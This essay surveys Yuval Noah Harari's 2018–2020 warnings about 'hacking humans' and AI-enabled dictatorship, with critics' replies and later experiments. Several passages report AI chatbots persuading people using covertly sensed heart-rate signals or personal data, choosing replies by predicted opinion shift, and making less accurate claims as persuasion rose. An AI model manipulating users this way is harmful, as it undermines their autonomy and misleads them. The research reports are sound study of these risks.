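# Yuval Noah Harari on hacking humans and digital dictatorship, 2018 to 2020

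## The book, the essay and the talks

Yuval Noah Harari, born in 1976, is an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He trained as a medievalist and military historian, with an Oxford doctorate on the memoirs of Renaissance soldiers. He became famous for *Sapiens*, a history of the human species based on his undergraduate lectures and published in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014. Between January 2018 and January 2020, he addressed the politics of computing in one book, a handful of essays and a series of public talks. He argued that governments and companies would soon understand people better than people understand themselves, which he called hacking humans, and that artificial intelligence (AI) might give dictatorships the advantage that democracies had held in the late 20th century.

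Harari uses a few ordinary words, such as "algorithm", in unusually wide senses. In computing, an algorithm is a fixed series of steps that turns an input into a result, as in long division. Harari also counts the process by which an animal's body takes in signals, processes them chemically and produces a feeling or an action. Much of the rest of his argument depends on a premise from his second best-seller, *Homo Deus*, that there is no reason to think organic algorithms can do anything that non-organic ones will never match (quoted on the blog An Anthology of Thought & Emotion, 2017).

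In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples or practice instead of having a programmer write them. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018) illustrates this with Google's chess program AlphaZero. Its makers taught it no strategies. It played against itself for four hours, then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a former computer champion, winning 28 and drawing 72.

In these texts, liberalism means the belief that authority rests with the feelings and free choices of individuals, so voters decide who governs, customers decide which cars are good, and people decide whom to marry. It does not mean the political left, as it does in American usage. In *A Future Without Free Will*, a set of excerpts from his 2018 book, Harari calls the belief "neither natural nor very ancient".

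### From dataism to a warning

*Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016, asked what humans would do with godlike technical powers. Harari described an outlook he named dataism, which treats organisms and societies as systems for processing data and values the flow of data above everything else. In a talk on the book, transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), he said that medieval Europeans looked for authority in God, modern humanists look for it in human feelings, and dataists look for it in data. Dataists do so because they believe that a company with enough measurements of a person and enough computing power can build an algorithm that knows the person better than she knows herself.

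Harari's example was choosing a book. A medieval reader asked a priest, who recommended the Bible, while a modern reader browses a bookshop and trusts her instincts. Amazon now recommends titles based on what she and millions of similar customers have liked, and its Kindle reader also records which pages she reads slowly and where she stops reading. With face recognition, the device could also detect laughter or boredom. With sensors on her body, it could record how each sentence affected her blood pressure. In February 2017, Harari thought this last step was probably five to ten years away. The algorithm would only need to make better decisions than the average person, who often gets them badly wrong, for people to start asking it what to study or whom to marry.

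Much of what he said in 2018 was already in that talk. He spoke of hacking humans and of a "useless class" that the economy would no longer need. He described a North Korea in which everyone wears a bracelet that reports their anger, and an Israeli occupation of the West Bank that runs on automated surveillance. But he raised the bracelet and the occupation only when audience members asked about politics. His prepared remarks were mostly about upgraded humans and lost jobs, and he ended them by calling all of it possibilities, not a forecast.

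The main change in 2018 was in emphasis. Harari now raised digital dictatorship in the speech itself rather than in the question period. In April, appearing as a hologram from Tel Aviv, he said the greatest danger now facing liberal democracy was that information technology would make dictatorships more efficient, according to TED, which hosted the talk.

### Davos, January 2018

Harari gave the first of the warnings on 24 January 2018, from the main Congress Hall stage at the World Economic Forum, which gathers heads of government and company executives each winter in Davos, Switzerland. Danaylov (2018) recalls in *Yuval Harari at the World Economic Forum* that Harari came on between Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron. The recording on the Forum's page for the session, *Will the Future Be Human?* (World Economic Forum, 2018), lasts just under half an hour, with the journalist Gillian Tett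 as the other speaker.

He opened by saying that his listeners were probably among the last generations of *Homo sapiens*. Their successors would differ more from people today than people today differ from Neanderthals, because people would learn to engineer bodies, brains and minds. What those successors would be like depended on who controlled the data. Land, Harari said, was once the most important asset, and its concentration divided people into aristocrats and commoners. Then machines replaced land, and the division was between capitalists and workers. Data were now replacing machines. TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity* quotes his warning that if too few people held too much data, humanity "will split into species".

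Harari said data mattered so much more than factories had because it had become possible to hack human beings. Doing so took a great deal of computing power and data, above all biometric data, meaning measurements of the body such as pulse, blood pressure and brain activity. The Spanish Inquisition and the Soviet KGB could watch people and still not know what they felt, because they had neither the computers nor the knowledge of biology to make sense of what went on inside a body.

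Two revolutions were changing that, one in computer science and the other in biology, especially brain science. Machine learning could find patterns in more data than any human could read. Harari summarized a century and a half of research since Darwin as "organisms are algorithms", which The Sociable's *How to hack a human 101* used as its headline. If feelings and choices come from a biochemical process that follows rules, then someone who learns the rules and can measure the process can work out the result.

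The biometric sensor joins the two revolutions by turning biochemical events in the body and brain into electronic signals that a computer can store and analyse. Without it, biological knowledge and computing power have no shared data to work with. Diplomatic Courier, a foreign-affairs magazine, described the sensor as the first product of the merger.

Harari used himself as an example, saying that he had realised he was gay only at 21, after years of denial. He argued that a system tracking a teenager's eye movements and blood pressure while he watched videos could discover that he was gay before he knew it himself, and that the boy could not hide it from Amazon or the secret police. He then discussed the prospect of dictatorships that process information better than democracies do. Returning to engineering, he said that whoever can hack an organism can usually redesign it, so after four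 billion years of natural selection, human design might begin to shape life, some of which might be inorganic.

Harari ended by asking who should own the data, but did not answer. Unlike land and machines, he said, data have no fixed location and anyone can copy them. He thought large corporations already held too much data. Giving it to governments would curb the corporations but might lead to the dictatorships he feared, and he did not think politicians should be trusted with the future of life. He asked scientists, philosophers, lawyers and poets to work on the problem. The writer at TechTalks complained, fairly, that he had ignored the option of giving people ownership of the data about them. In his essay that autumn, Harari did at least list that option.

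A month later, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2018) made a more basic objection in *Biometric Data and the Rise of Digital Dictatorship*. He argued that every instrument has a limited range and precision, and that nobody is likely to monitor some 85 billion neurons and the trillions of connections between them. He also noted that Harari was vague about timing, suggesting decades or possibly a century. The objection weakens the talk's claims about deciphering and redesigning life much more than its political claims. Gleiser acknowledged this, writing that governments and companies could do a lot of damage with far less detail.

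### The book and the essays of 2018

*21 Lessons for the 21st Century* appeared in Britain on 30 August 2018 and in the United States on 4 September. Harari wrote it for general readers about the present, after covering the past in *Sapiens* and the future in *Homo Deus*. Most of its 21 chapters cover other subjects, including religion, immigration, terrorism and meditation. The claims about hacking and dictatorship are in the first part, "The Technological Challenge", mainly in the chapters on work, liberty and equality.

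Harari observes that machines used to compete with workers mainly in manual skills, which left workers the cognitive ones. AI competes in those as well, and he knows of no third kind of skill to which workers could move. He expects teams of humans and computers to do well for a while. In chess, such teams beat computers playing alone for some years after IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, until the programs became so strong that the human partner added nothing.

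Harari also argues that it might make sense to replace every human in some lines of work even while a few of them still do the job better than AI. When a new disease appears, nobody can update all the world's doctors at once, but a network of AI doctors could receive the news in a split second. New jobs would appear, but most would demand high skill, and they too would change and vanish, so people would have to retrain several times in their lives. By 2050, some might lack the education or stamina to do so, and they would form the useless class.

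Chess is a narrow basis for such a broad conclusion. A chess program can play itself millions of times and learn for certain who won, but police stations and clinics offer nothing like that. The point about updating doesn't depend on the chess example. The political consequence, which Harari had drawn in his 2017 talk, is the more original part of the argument. A state that no longer needs the masses loses a reason to look after them. Even Hitler and Stalin, he said, paid for schools and hospitals because they needed millions of healthy, literate soldiers and workers.

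In the chapter on liberty, Harari makes his argument about hacking: feelings were people's best guide as long as no outsider could read them, but once algorithms can, authority may pass from people to machines. At Davos he had treated biological knowledge as background to computing power and data, but in the book he made it a separate factor in a short formula. He returns to the ownership of data in the chapter on equality. He writes that the data gathered by companies such as Google, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent are worth more than their advertising revenue, even though these companies look like sellers of advertising. He compares users who give away their data for free email and cat videos to African and Native American tribes who sold whole countries to Europeans for beads.

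Within weeks, two essays brought this material to newspaper and magazine readers. The *Guardian* essay, on "the myth of freedom", appeared on 14 September and focused on free will. *Is belief in free will dangerous?* (2018), a commentary published two days later on Why Evolution Is True, says the essay argues that belief in free will endangers liberalism, a system Harari favours.

The other, "Why Technology Favors Tyranny", ran in the October issue of *The Atlantic*, in a series on whether democracy was dying. It was online before the *Guardian* piece, since Wadler (2018) recommended it on 5 September in a blog post, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*. Harari adapted it from the book, mostly by changing the order. He begins with democracy, calling it a "blip" in a history of kings and oligarchs and attributing its success to 20th-century technology. He then interprets the politics of 2016 in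 that light. The Russian and Chinese revolutions, he argues, were carried out by people who were vital to the economy but had no political power, whereas many supporters of Brexit and Donald Trump still had political power but feared they were losing their economic value. Despite blaming technology in the title, Harari concedes that it is debatable how far technology caused the crisis of liberalism, since most people were barely aware of AI.

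On 4 October *WIRED* published *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself* (Thompson, 2018), a conversation between Harari and Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who had become a critic of the industry. The magazine's editor, Nicholas Thompson, asked Harari to explain what hacking a human means, and his reply is the most concise definition he gave. Harris knew from working in the industry how apps hold people's attention, and his presence made Harari's long-range claim read as a comment on products already in use.

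### Stanford and the second Davos

On 22 April 2019 Harari debated the argument on stage at Stanford University with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a leading figure in image recognition. Nine months later he returned to Davos and made two appearances that are easy to confuse.

The first was a panel on 21 January 2020 with Ren Zhengfei, chief executive of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, which the United States had blacklisted the year before. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, chaired the discussion, which was about the technological arms race between the United States and China. According to the transcript, Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei and Yuval Noah Harari at Davos* (2020), Harari compared the race to 19th-century imperialism. He said that a power that held all the data on a country would not need to send soldiers, and the country would become a "data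 colony".

Ren replied that people had feared trains and atomic energy too and had learned to use both. He did not expect electronics to enter human minds within 20 or 30 years, and Harari agreed. Ren was non-committal on whether a company could come to know people better than they know themselves. Axios' *Huawei CEO at Davos* (2020) gives his reply as "We do not rule out this possibility". Harari was less sure here than he usually sounded. Early in the session he said that the world was "very close" to the point at which humans can be hacked, but he later remarked that he was no technologist and asked the technologists in the hall whether that point was near.

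The second appearance was a solo speech, "How to Survive the 21st Century", which Harari gave on 23 January 2020. The World Economic Forum's photograph of him at the session has that date, and its *Dispatches from the frontline of the 'war on nature'* (2020) quotes the speech among the events of the meeting's third day, which was the 23rd. A repost, Harari (2020), in *Davos 2020*, is dated 24 January, probably because the Forum put the text online that day.

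In the speech, which the Forum published as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (Harari, 2020), he named three existential threats to humanity: nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption. He treated the first two as familiar and spent most of his time on the third. His discussion of it covered nearly everything he had been saying since 2018, including the useless class, data colonies, digital dictatorships, algorithms that decide who gets a loan, and the redesign of life. He argued that no country could deal with any of the three threats alone, because each would say that it did not want killer robots but could not trust its rivals not to develop them.

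The third threat, from technology, differs in kind from the other two. Nuclear war and ecological collapse could kill enormous numbers of people, while a useless class or a data colony is an injustice that people live through. When Harari did speak of extinction, near the end, he described it as a result of war. If the global order falls apart and states go back to fighting one another constantly, with this century's technology in their hands, the species "will probably annihilate itself". Short of that, he feared that technology would lead people to stop making the decisions in their own lives, and that their engineered descendants might be intelligent and disciplined but have no compassion.

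## What it means to hack a human

In the *WIRED* conversation with Thompson, Harari said that to hack a human is to understand what is happening in her body, brain and mind well enough to predict what she will do. He said that whoever can do that can usually also manipulate and control her, and may even be able to replace her. He said the key is whether somebody can understand a person better than she understands herself.

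Taken strictly, hacking a human requires information about what is going on inside that particular person, so the term is narrower than it sounds. A persuader can succeed while knowing nothing about the individual. Harris, who performed magic as a child, pointed out that a good trick works on a nuclear physicist as well as on anyone else. Surveillance gives a secret police force a record of what people do, but not why they do it. Habit-forming design works from averages. Harris described opening one YouTube video after lunch and still watching three hours later, because the site picks each next video based on what has kept some two billion other people clicking.

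Harris and Thompson both used "hack" more loosely than in its strict sense. Harris, in remarks recorded by openparliament.ca, a site that publishes Canadian parliamentary debates, credited Harari with the word and explained it by comparing it to magic. Thompson, in *Will AI Enhance or Hack Humanity?*, the transcript of the Stanford debate he moderated, suggested that his phone had already hacked his brain a little, and asked what future hacking would add. Harari answered, "much more of the same, but on a much larger scale". The word therefore covers both something most people already live with and something nobody has yet done, so evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

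### The equation and the argument behind it

Harari summarized the idea as a formula, B × C × D = HH, where biological knowledge multiplied by computing power and data equals the ability to hack humans. In the book and at Davos, he wrote the right-hand side as "AHH" as a joke.

Because Harari multiplies the three factors, one factor near zero brings the whole result near zero. This is his explanation of why the KGB could watch people for years without hacking them. If the factors were added instead, a state with enough files could make up for knowing no biology. Multiplication also implies that holding down any one factor is enough to prevent hacking. But a large factor can compensate for a small one that is above zero. For example, 0.1 × 10 × 10 equals 1 × 1 × 10. The formula therefore does not show that a hacker needs much brain science. Nobody has units for any of these quantities, so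 the formula can't be used to calculate anything, and it is best read as a claim that all three factors are necessary.

Of the things Harari says are needed to hack a human, biological knowledge is the one in doubt. At Stanford, he told Fei-Fei Li that his biggest fear was AI researchers talking to biologists, because real hacking begins with data about people's hearts and brains rather than their searches and purchases.

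Spelled out, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Feelings and choices are biological processes.
2. Someone with enough biological knowledge, computing power and data can predict how those processes will turn out.
3. The predictions need not be perfect, only better than the person's own knowledge of herself.
4. Whoever can predict a person's choices can usually manipulate them.
5. So "the voter knows best" and "the customer is always right" lose their basis, because both treat feelings as an authority that no outsider can reach.

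Premise 1 is ordinary materialism, and it does not imply premise 2. The weather is a physical process too, and nobody can say whether it will rain in a given town on a given afternoon next spring. Harari gets around this with premise 3. He agreed at Stanford that no AI will ever know anyone perfectly. But, as in his 2017 talk, he compares algorithms with people's own poor judgment, so even terrible algorithms can take over if they are "a bit less terrible than us".

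That threshold is sensible for deciding whether to take an algorithm's advice but odd for manipulation. Harris gave two examples in the *WIRED* conversation. Flattery feels good even when the flatterer has said he is making it up, and a person wearing a virtual-reality headset at the edge of a virtual cliff does not want to be pushed, although she knows she is in a room. The manipulator in these cases knows nothing that the victim doesn't, so manipulating someone may be easier than Harari's threshold implies. Deserving a person's trust takes more than the threshold requires, because a system may understand her very well and still work for a company that wants to sell her something.

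### The teenager and the soft drink

In the *WIRED* conversation, Harari applied his Davos example of the teenager whose eye movements reveal that he is gay before he knows it to advertising. In his scenario, Coca-Cola has an algorithm that can detect this and Pepsi does not. Coca-Cola shows the boy a commercial with a shirtless man, and Pepsi shows him the usual girl in a bikini. The next morning he buys a Coke and believes he chose it freely. In the book, Harari adds that information like this will be worth billions.

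He told the Stanford audience that such algorithms were already possible, and that though imperfect they would do better than the average teenager. Li was not so sure, and a hypothetical example shows the problem with his claim. In a group of 1,000 boys, 30 are gay and none of the 30 knows it yet. An algorithm that is right about 90 percent of the gay boys and 90 percent of the straight ones would correctly flag 27 boys as gay and wrongly flag 97, so fewer than a quarter of those flagged would be gay. Overall it would be right about 900 boys, while the boys themselves, who all believe they are straight, would be right about 970. It would therefore do better than the boys who don't know they are gay, but worse than the average boy.

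The errors would offer people little protection. A soft-drink company loses very little by showing 97 boys the wrong commercial, and a police force that persecutes gay men may not care about 97 false accusations.

The example also supports the argument better than most would, because it has a right answer, which Harari himself learned at 21. No later discovery settles in the same way whether a person should have studied law or married someone else.

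Inferring what attracts the boy doesn't by itself give the company control over him, just as a weather forecaster can predict rain but can't stop it. To control him, the company also needs power over what he sees, and it needs to know how his shopping would differ if he saw the other commercial. Online platforms are better placed than the forecaster, since they can show different advertisements to millions of people and count the sales. But Harari assumes that the shirtless man would sell this boy more Coke. That is a claim about advertising rather than biology, and it would take an experiment to show whether the effect is large or tiny.

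### Authority without a tyrant

Unlike manipulation, what Harari calls the transfer of authority doesn't need a manipulator, and he expected it even in countries that remain free. In the *Atlantic* essay, he points out that within two decades billions of people came to trust Google's search engine to find reliable information for them, and then to guide them around town. Each step made sense, but it also left people less able to do the job unaided, which made the next step easier.

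Harari turns next to careers. In his account, a student picks a degree under pressure from parents, friends and professors, with little idea of what the profession demands or of her own strengths, so an algorithm would not have to be brilliant to choose better. He then extends the argument to choosing a partner and, at Stanford, to voting. He imagines Anna Karenina asking Siri whether to stay with her husband or elope with Count Vronsky.

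The book ties this to hacking by arguing that as manipulation improves, feelings become less reliable guides, until people are like a pilot with vertigo who must ignore his senses and trust the instruments. Hacking would then strengthen the case for relying on algorithms, both by improving them and by making people's own feelings less trustworthy.

The weak point in Harari's argument is the word "better". Drivers agree that a shorter journey is better and find out within the hour whether the map was right, but there is no agreed measure of a good marriage. Harari raised this objection himself when he told Li about a Google engineer who knew how to maximize the time people spend on a website, because he could measure it, but did not know what it would mean to maximize human flourishing. An algorithm that advises on careers may well maximize something that is easy to count, and people may follow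 its advice because the maps were good. If so, they would have less reason to trust it than Harari suggests, but they would be no less likely to let it decide for them.

### Whether hacking needs the denial of free will

In the *Guardian* essay, Harari called free will a myth that came from Christian theology, where it explained why God may justly punish sinners. Humans have a will and make choices, he wrote, but those choices depend on genes, biochemistry, family and culture, which nobody chooses. He thought the myth had become dangerous because people who believe in it will be the easiest to manipulate, since they won't accept that anyone could manipulate them.

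The biologist Jerry Coyne, who writes the blog Why Evolution Is True, shares Harari's disbelief in free will but found most of his argument unconvincing. Coyne suspects that the feeling of choosing freely evolved and was not invented by theologians. He thinks liberalism can be justified by the societies it produces, so even a nation of strict determinists could support it. He found it far-fetched that people who believe in free will are especially vulnerable to manipulation. He also noted that Harari's target is libertarian free will, the idea that a person could have chosen differently even if everything leading up to the choice had been exactly the same.

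Compatibilists, who hold that freedom is consistent with determinism, define freedom differently. On their view, a choice can have causes and still be a person's own, provided that the causes work through her reasons and values. Evidence and a drug in her coffee can both change a juror's mind, but only the evidence leaves the verdict her own. By this standard, having desires that come from genes he did not choose does not make the boy less free. He may be less free when a company uses a desire he is unaware of to steer him toward a purchase that he would explain differently.

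Harari needs this distinction too. If no choice has ever been free, the boy who buys Coke is no less free than the boy who buys Pepsi, and it is hard to see what the complaint about hacking is. Harari comes close to conceding the point in the book, where he writes that it was reasonable "for all practical purposes" to call the will free as long as nobody outside could see the forces that shaped it. This defines freedom as the absence of outside control, which a compatibilist could mostly accept.

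The premises do not require determinism either. A campaign that sways three voters in a hundred can win a close election whether or not those voters have free will. It only needs people to respond to messages in fairly regular ways.

The remaining claim is psychological, that believers in free will lower their guard. One of Coyne's readers defended it by quoting the psychologist John Bargh, who cites a 1994 paper by Tim Wilson and Nancy Brekke for the finding that people worry little about attempts to influence them because they think they control their own judgments. But determinists can also be overconfident about controlling their judgments, and suspicion is only a partial defence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. Telling participants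 that the model was biased against their party reduced its success in correcting them by 28 percent.

### Reading feelings from the body

The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan attacked premise 2 in *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (Current Affairs, 2022). She argued that emotions cannot be inferred from bodily measurements without their context, because an old enemy, a new lover and a cup of coffee can all make the heart beat harder. More sensors do not solve the problem, and neither do cameras, because facial movements have no fixed emotional meaning. She also denied that organisms are merely algorithms. Living things keep changing the surroundings they respond to, as a beaver does by building a dam, and she thought this made it nearly impossible to predict accurately whom people will love or how well they will do in a job.

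She had other complaints about his science. In *Homo Deus* Harari wrote that the dataist view of life had conquered most of the scientific establishment, but three of the four books he cited for this were by non-scientists. *Sapiens* has chimpanzees fighting cheetahs, though the two species live in different parts of Africa. Such slips are a reason to check Harari's claims, but they don't affect whether a computer can detect anger from a person's pulse.

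Harari has a partial answer to that question. In his North Korean example, the state would know that the leader was on the radio when the listener's blood pressure rose. This context narrows the possible causes but doesn't settle which one is right, because fear, pride and coffee can also raise blood pressure.

Narayanan's more troubling point is that the claim could do harm if people believe it. People who accept that machines know them better than they know themselves may let an algorithm without that insight decide who is employable or who is a security risk. She noted that companies had already screened millions of job applicants with software, without any peer-reviewed evidence that it could predict their performance. Her remarks about the general limits of AI have become outdated since 2022, but her warning that authority can pass to algorithms that only seem to be better still holds.

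A recent experiment comes close to Harari's scenario. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets each hold four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the headset sent the participant's heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot. During the first two, participants did not know that it could do this. In those two, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four, participants' opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

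The result does not show that the chatbot read anyone's feelings. It was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone only when it received the signals. With the same instructions and a stranger's heart rate, it might have done just as well. It also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, and this blunter style may have been what people found persuasive. Wei and colleagues treat the measurements as ambiguous hints, not as readings of emotion.

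After participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved towards its position no less than before. They always learned about it halfway through the session, so the effect of knowing is hard to separate from the effects of practice or fatigue.

### How much personal data adds to persuasion

When Harari and Harris spoke in 2018, the obvious example was Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained data on Facebook users. Harris described the method as working out someone's personality and then tailoring a political message to it. He added that a researcher could now infer people's main personality traits from their click patterns with 80 percent accuracy.

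Inferring traits in this way is well established. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which AI systems inferred personal attributes from Facebook likes, status updates and the pictures people liked on Flickr. But researchers usually measure personality by questionnaire, so a high accuracy score means that the program's inferences match what people say about themselves, and cannot show that the program knows them better than they know themselves.

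It does not show that a tailored message changes votes, either, and Harris gave no figure for such an effect. Targeting helps only if different people respond differently to the same message. Salvi and colleagues note that some researchers dispute this, although most accept that targeting has some power. The fact that Cambridge Analytica had the data is therefore poor evidence that it changed how people voted.

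Language models made the question much easier to test, since they can write a different argument for every reader, but early results conflicted. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in studies with 1,788 participants that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than untailored ones. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that political messages from GPT-4 were persuasive, but that tailoring them to the reader made them no more so. They wrote in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they had never called personalization ineffective and expected other experiments to find an advantage.

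Salvi and colleagues ran 600 short debates in which 900 participants faced either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent had six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 percent compared with a human opponent who lacked them. The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, but that claim rested on a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew it in *Author Correction* and put the advantage at 49 percent, with a confidence interval from −3 to +128 percent. The experiment was too small to tell whether personal data helped GPT-4 a good deal or not at all.

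In the largest test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement before and after on a 100-point scale. Some models were given people's stated opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions demographic and political details as well. This personalization made the models 0.43 points more persuasive, and no version added more than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

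More recent research on selling is no more favorable to targeting. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports experiments with 618 people in which matching a message to personality had weak and inconsistent effects until the researchers tied each message to the core features of the product or action it recommended.

Harari could fairly reply that a few survey answers are nothing like years of searches, purchases and heartbeats. None of these large experiments tested data of that depth, so they do not rule out that it would add far more. But they are evidence against the idea that persuasion requires it. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict, at each turn of a conversation, how far each possible reply would shift a person's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the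 highest predicted effect. This made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive. The method uses prediction to manipulate people, much as Harari described, but it needed only computing power and tens of thousands of earlier conversations, not biology.

Harari's *Atlantic* essay warns of bots that identify people's deepest fears, hatreds and cravings and use these against them. In the British experiments, the chatbots that changed the most minds instead made the most factual claims in a conversation, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

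## Why Harari thought AI would favour dictatorship

Harari's political warning rests on a comparison that has little to do with hacking anyone. In the *Atlantic* essay, he says that people usually see democracy and dictatorship as rival ethical systems, when they are really rival ways of processing data. From there the argument has four steps:

1. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates both in one place.
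2. With 20th-century technology concentration was inefficient, because nobody could process everything fast enough to decide well.
3. Machine learning can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and it works better when it has more.
4. So the main handicap of dictatorships in the last century may become their decisive advantage in this one.

As evidence for the second step, he cites the Soviet Union, whose overloaded centre was, he writes, one reason it made far worse decisions than the United States and fell behind economically. For the third, he compares a database holding everything about a billion people with one that protects privacy and holds partial information about a million. He writes that a government that made all its citizens have their DNA sequenced and share their medical records would gain an immense advantage in medical research. A dictatorship of this kind might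 therefore win through competence, such as better hospitals, as much as through cruelty.

The Soviet failure has another explanation, though. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge planners most need is scattered among people on the spot, and that much of it never reaches the capital in usable form. Soviet managers also often had good reason to falsify the figures they did send. Harari's argument holds only if slowness was a bigger problem than bad information, because computers fed bad information would have brought planners to the wrong decisions sooner.

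### What a thousand times more data buys

More data generally improves an algorithm, but with diminishing returns. Suppose, for illustration, that error falls as the amount of data to the power 0.1. Harari compares data on a billion people with data on a million, which is a thousandfold difference. Since 1,000 to the power −0.1 is about 0.5, the larger dataset would only halve the error, and halving it again would take data on a trillion people.

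The gap between real rivals is much narrower. China has about four times as many people as the United States, which on the same assumption would make its error 13 percent lower. Better engineers could cancel that lead, so it is hard to call it decisive. These estimates depend heavily on the exponent, and at 0.3 a thousandfold increase would cut the error to about an eighth. Even halving the number of mistakes would be well worth having in cancer screening.

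The calculation also assumes that the extra data are as truthful as the rest, which is where Harari's critics have concentrated.

### Frightened citizens and obliging officials

The political scientist Henry Farrell (2019) suggested in *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine* that machine learning may magnify the weaknesses of authoritarian rule, though he called this no more than a plausible conjecture. An algorithm that learns from biased police records sends officers back to the same groups, and the resulting arrests are added to the records it learns from. Democracies have this problem too, but the people it harms can organize and complain. In a dictatorship, few people will tell the leader that his system is wrong. Farrell expected the combination of machine learning and authoritarian rule to be crueller and less stable than people feared.

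He later developed the idea with two colleagues, partly out of annoyance at Harari's essay. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) gives the example of Wuhan. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting disease. When a new coronavirus appeared in late 2019, the local authorities did not use it. They punished the doctor who first reported the illness, and kept announcing "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over. Beijing had the reporting system and presumably the computers, but it lacked officials willing to send bad news.

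One of Farrell's readers found a gap in the conjecture. "Bias" can mean either a false picture of the world or an accurate picture of something unjust. If a persecuted minority really does produce more dissidents, an algorithm that directs more police at that minority is unjust but not obviously a danger to the regime.

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested the false-data problem on censorship. Farrell (2023) reports in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese counterpart of Twitter, with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. Giving the censoring algorithm more self-censored posts like these barely improved it, but giving it Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly. In an abstract quoted in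 Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang adds that accuracy falls as repression rises, and falls furthest in a crisis, when people reveal what they think. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

This is the most direct evidence against Harari's third step. The quantity of data hardly mattered, and the useful data came from sources the censors couldn't reach. Another reader compared this to a victorious Soviet Union having to keep Finland capitalist in order to learn prices.

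Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that even the foreign data only partly fill the gap, because the puns and coded phrases of Weibo rarely appear on Western sites. He reports that AI now does the first scan while human censors still judge the ambiguous cases. He takes some hope from this, but his opening example is less encouraging. In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. No censor could have prepared for that conversation, yet Chinese platforms soon suppressed the topic, and one WeChat user found that a private joke about immortality never reached his colleague.

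A regime may not need to know what its people think. A third reader replied to Farrell that China's Communist Party has ruled since 1949 using reports from officials and informants. A ruler who can't foresee a protest may still be able to stop it from spreading.

### Monitoring everyone

Harari has an answer to the problem of false data, although he never presented it as one. If people will not say what they feel, the state can try to read it from their bodies, as it does with the biometric bracelet in his imagined North Korea. In the 2020 speech, he describes a listener who claps and smiles at the leader's broadcast but is in the gulag the next day because the bracelet detected anger.

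Apart from the doubts about reading emotion from a pulse, the system would be difficult to train. The state would need correctly labelled examples of loyal and disloyal listeners. To get them, it would have to ask North Koreans about their own loyalty, and they would have every reason to lie.

A second difficulty is false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that is 99 percent accurate in a population where one person in 10,000 is a real threat. In a country of 26 million, roughly the size of North Korea, it would catch nearly all of the 2,600 threats but also flag about 260,000 innocent people. If the state raises the threshold for an alarm, it flags fewer innocent people but misses more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no improvement in AI can remove this dilemma. That is strictly true, but improvement can make the dilemma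 much smaller. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the false alarms would fall to about 2,600, and about half the people flagged would be real threats.

They also expect false alarms to provoke a backlash, but whether that happens depends on the regime. A regime that already fills prison camps may not mind imprisoning innocent people, and fear of the bracelet would keep many people quiet whether or not it worked. A ruler who watches only a few thousand people would also face fewer false alarms. Harari similarly told his audience at Davos that Stalin's state monitored the communist elite more closely than anyone else, and that future surveillance regimes would do the same.

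His real-world example is the West Bank, where he says Israel has built "a working prototype for a total-surveillance regime". Israel monitors Palestinians' calls, posts and journeys with microphones, cameras, drones and spy software. Algorithms pick out possible threats, and surprisingly few soldiers are enough to control some 2.5 million people. He describes a labourer who in October 2017 posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning!" Facebook's software translated this as "Hurt them", and the security forces arrested him.

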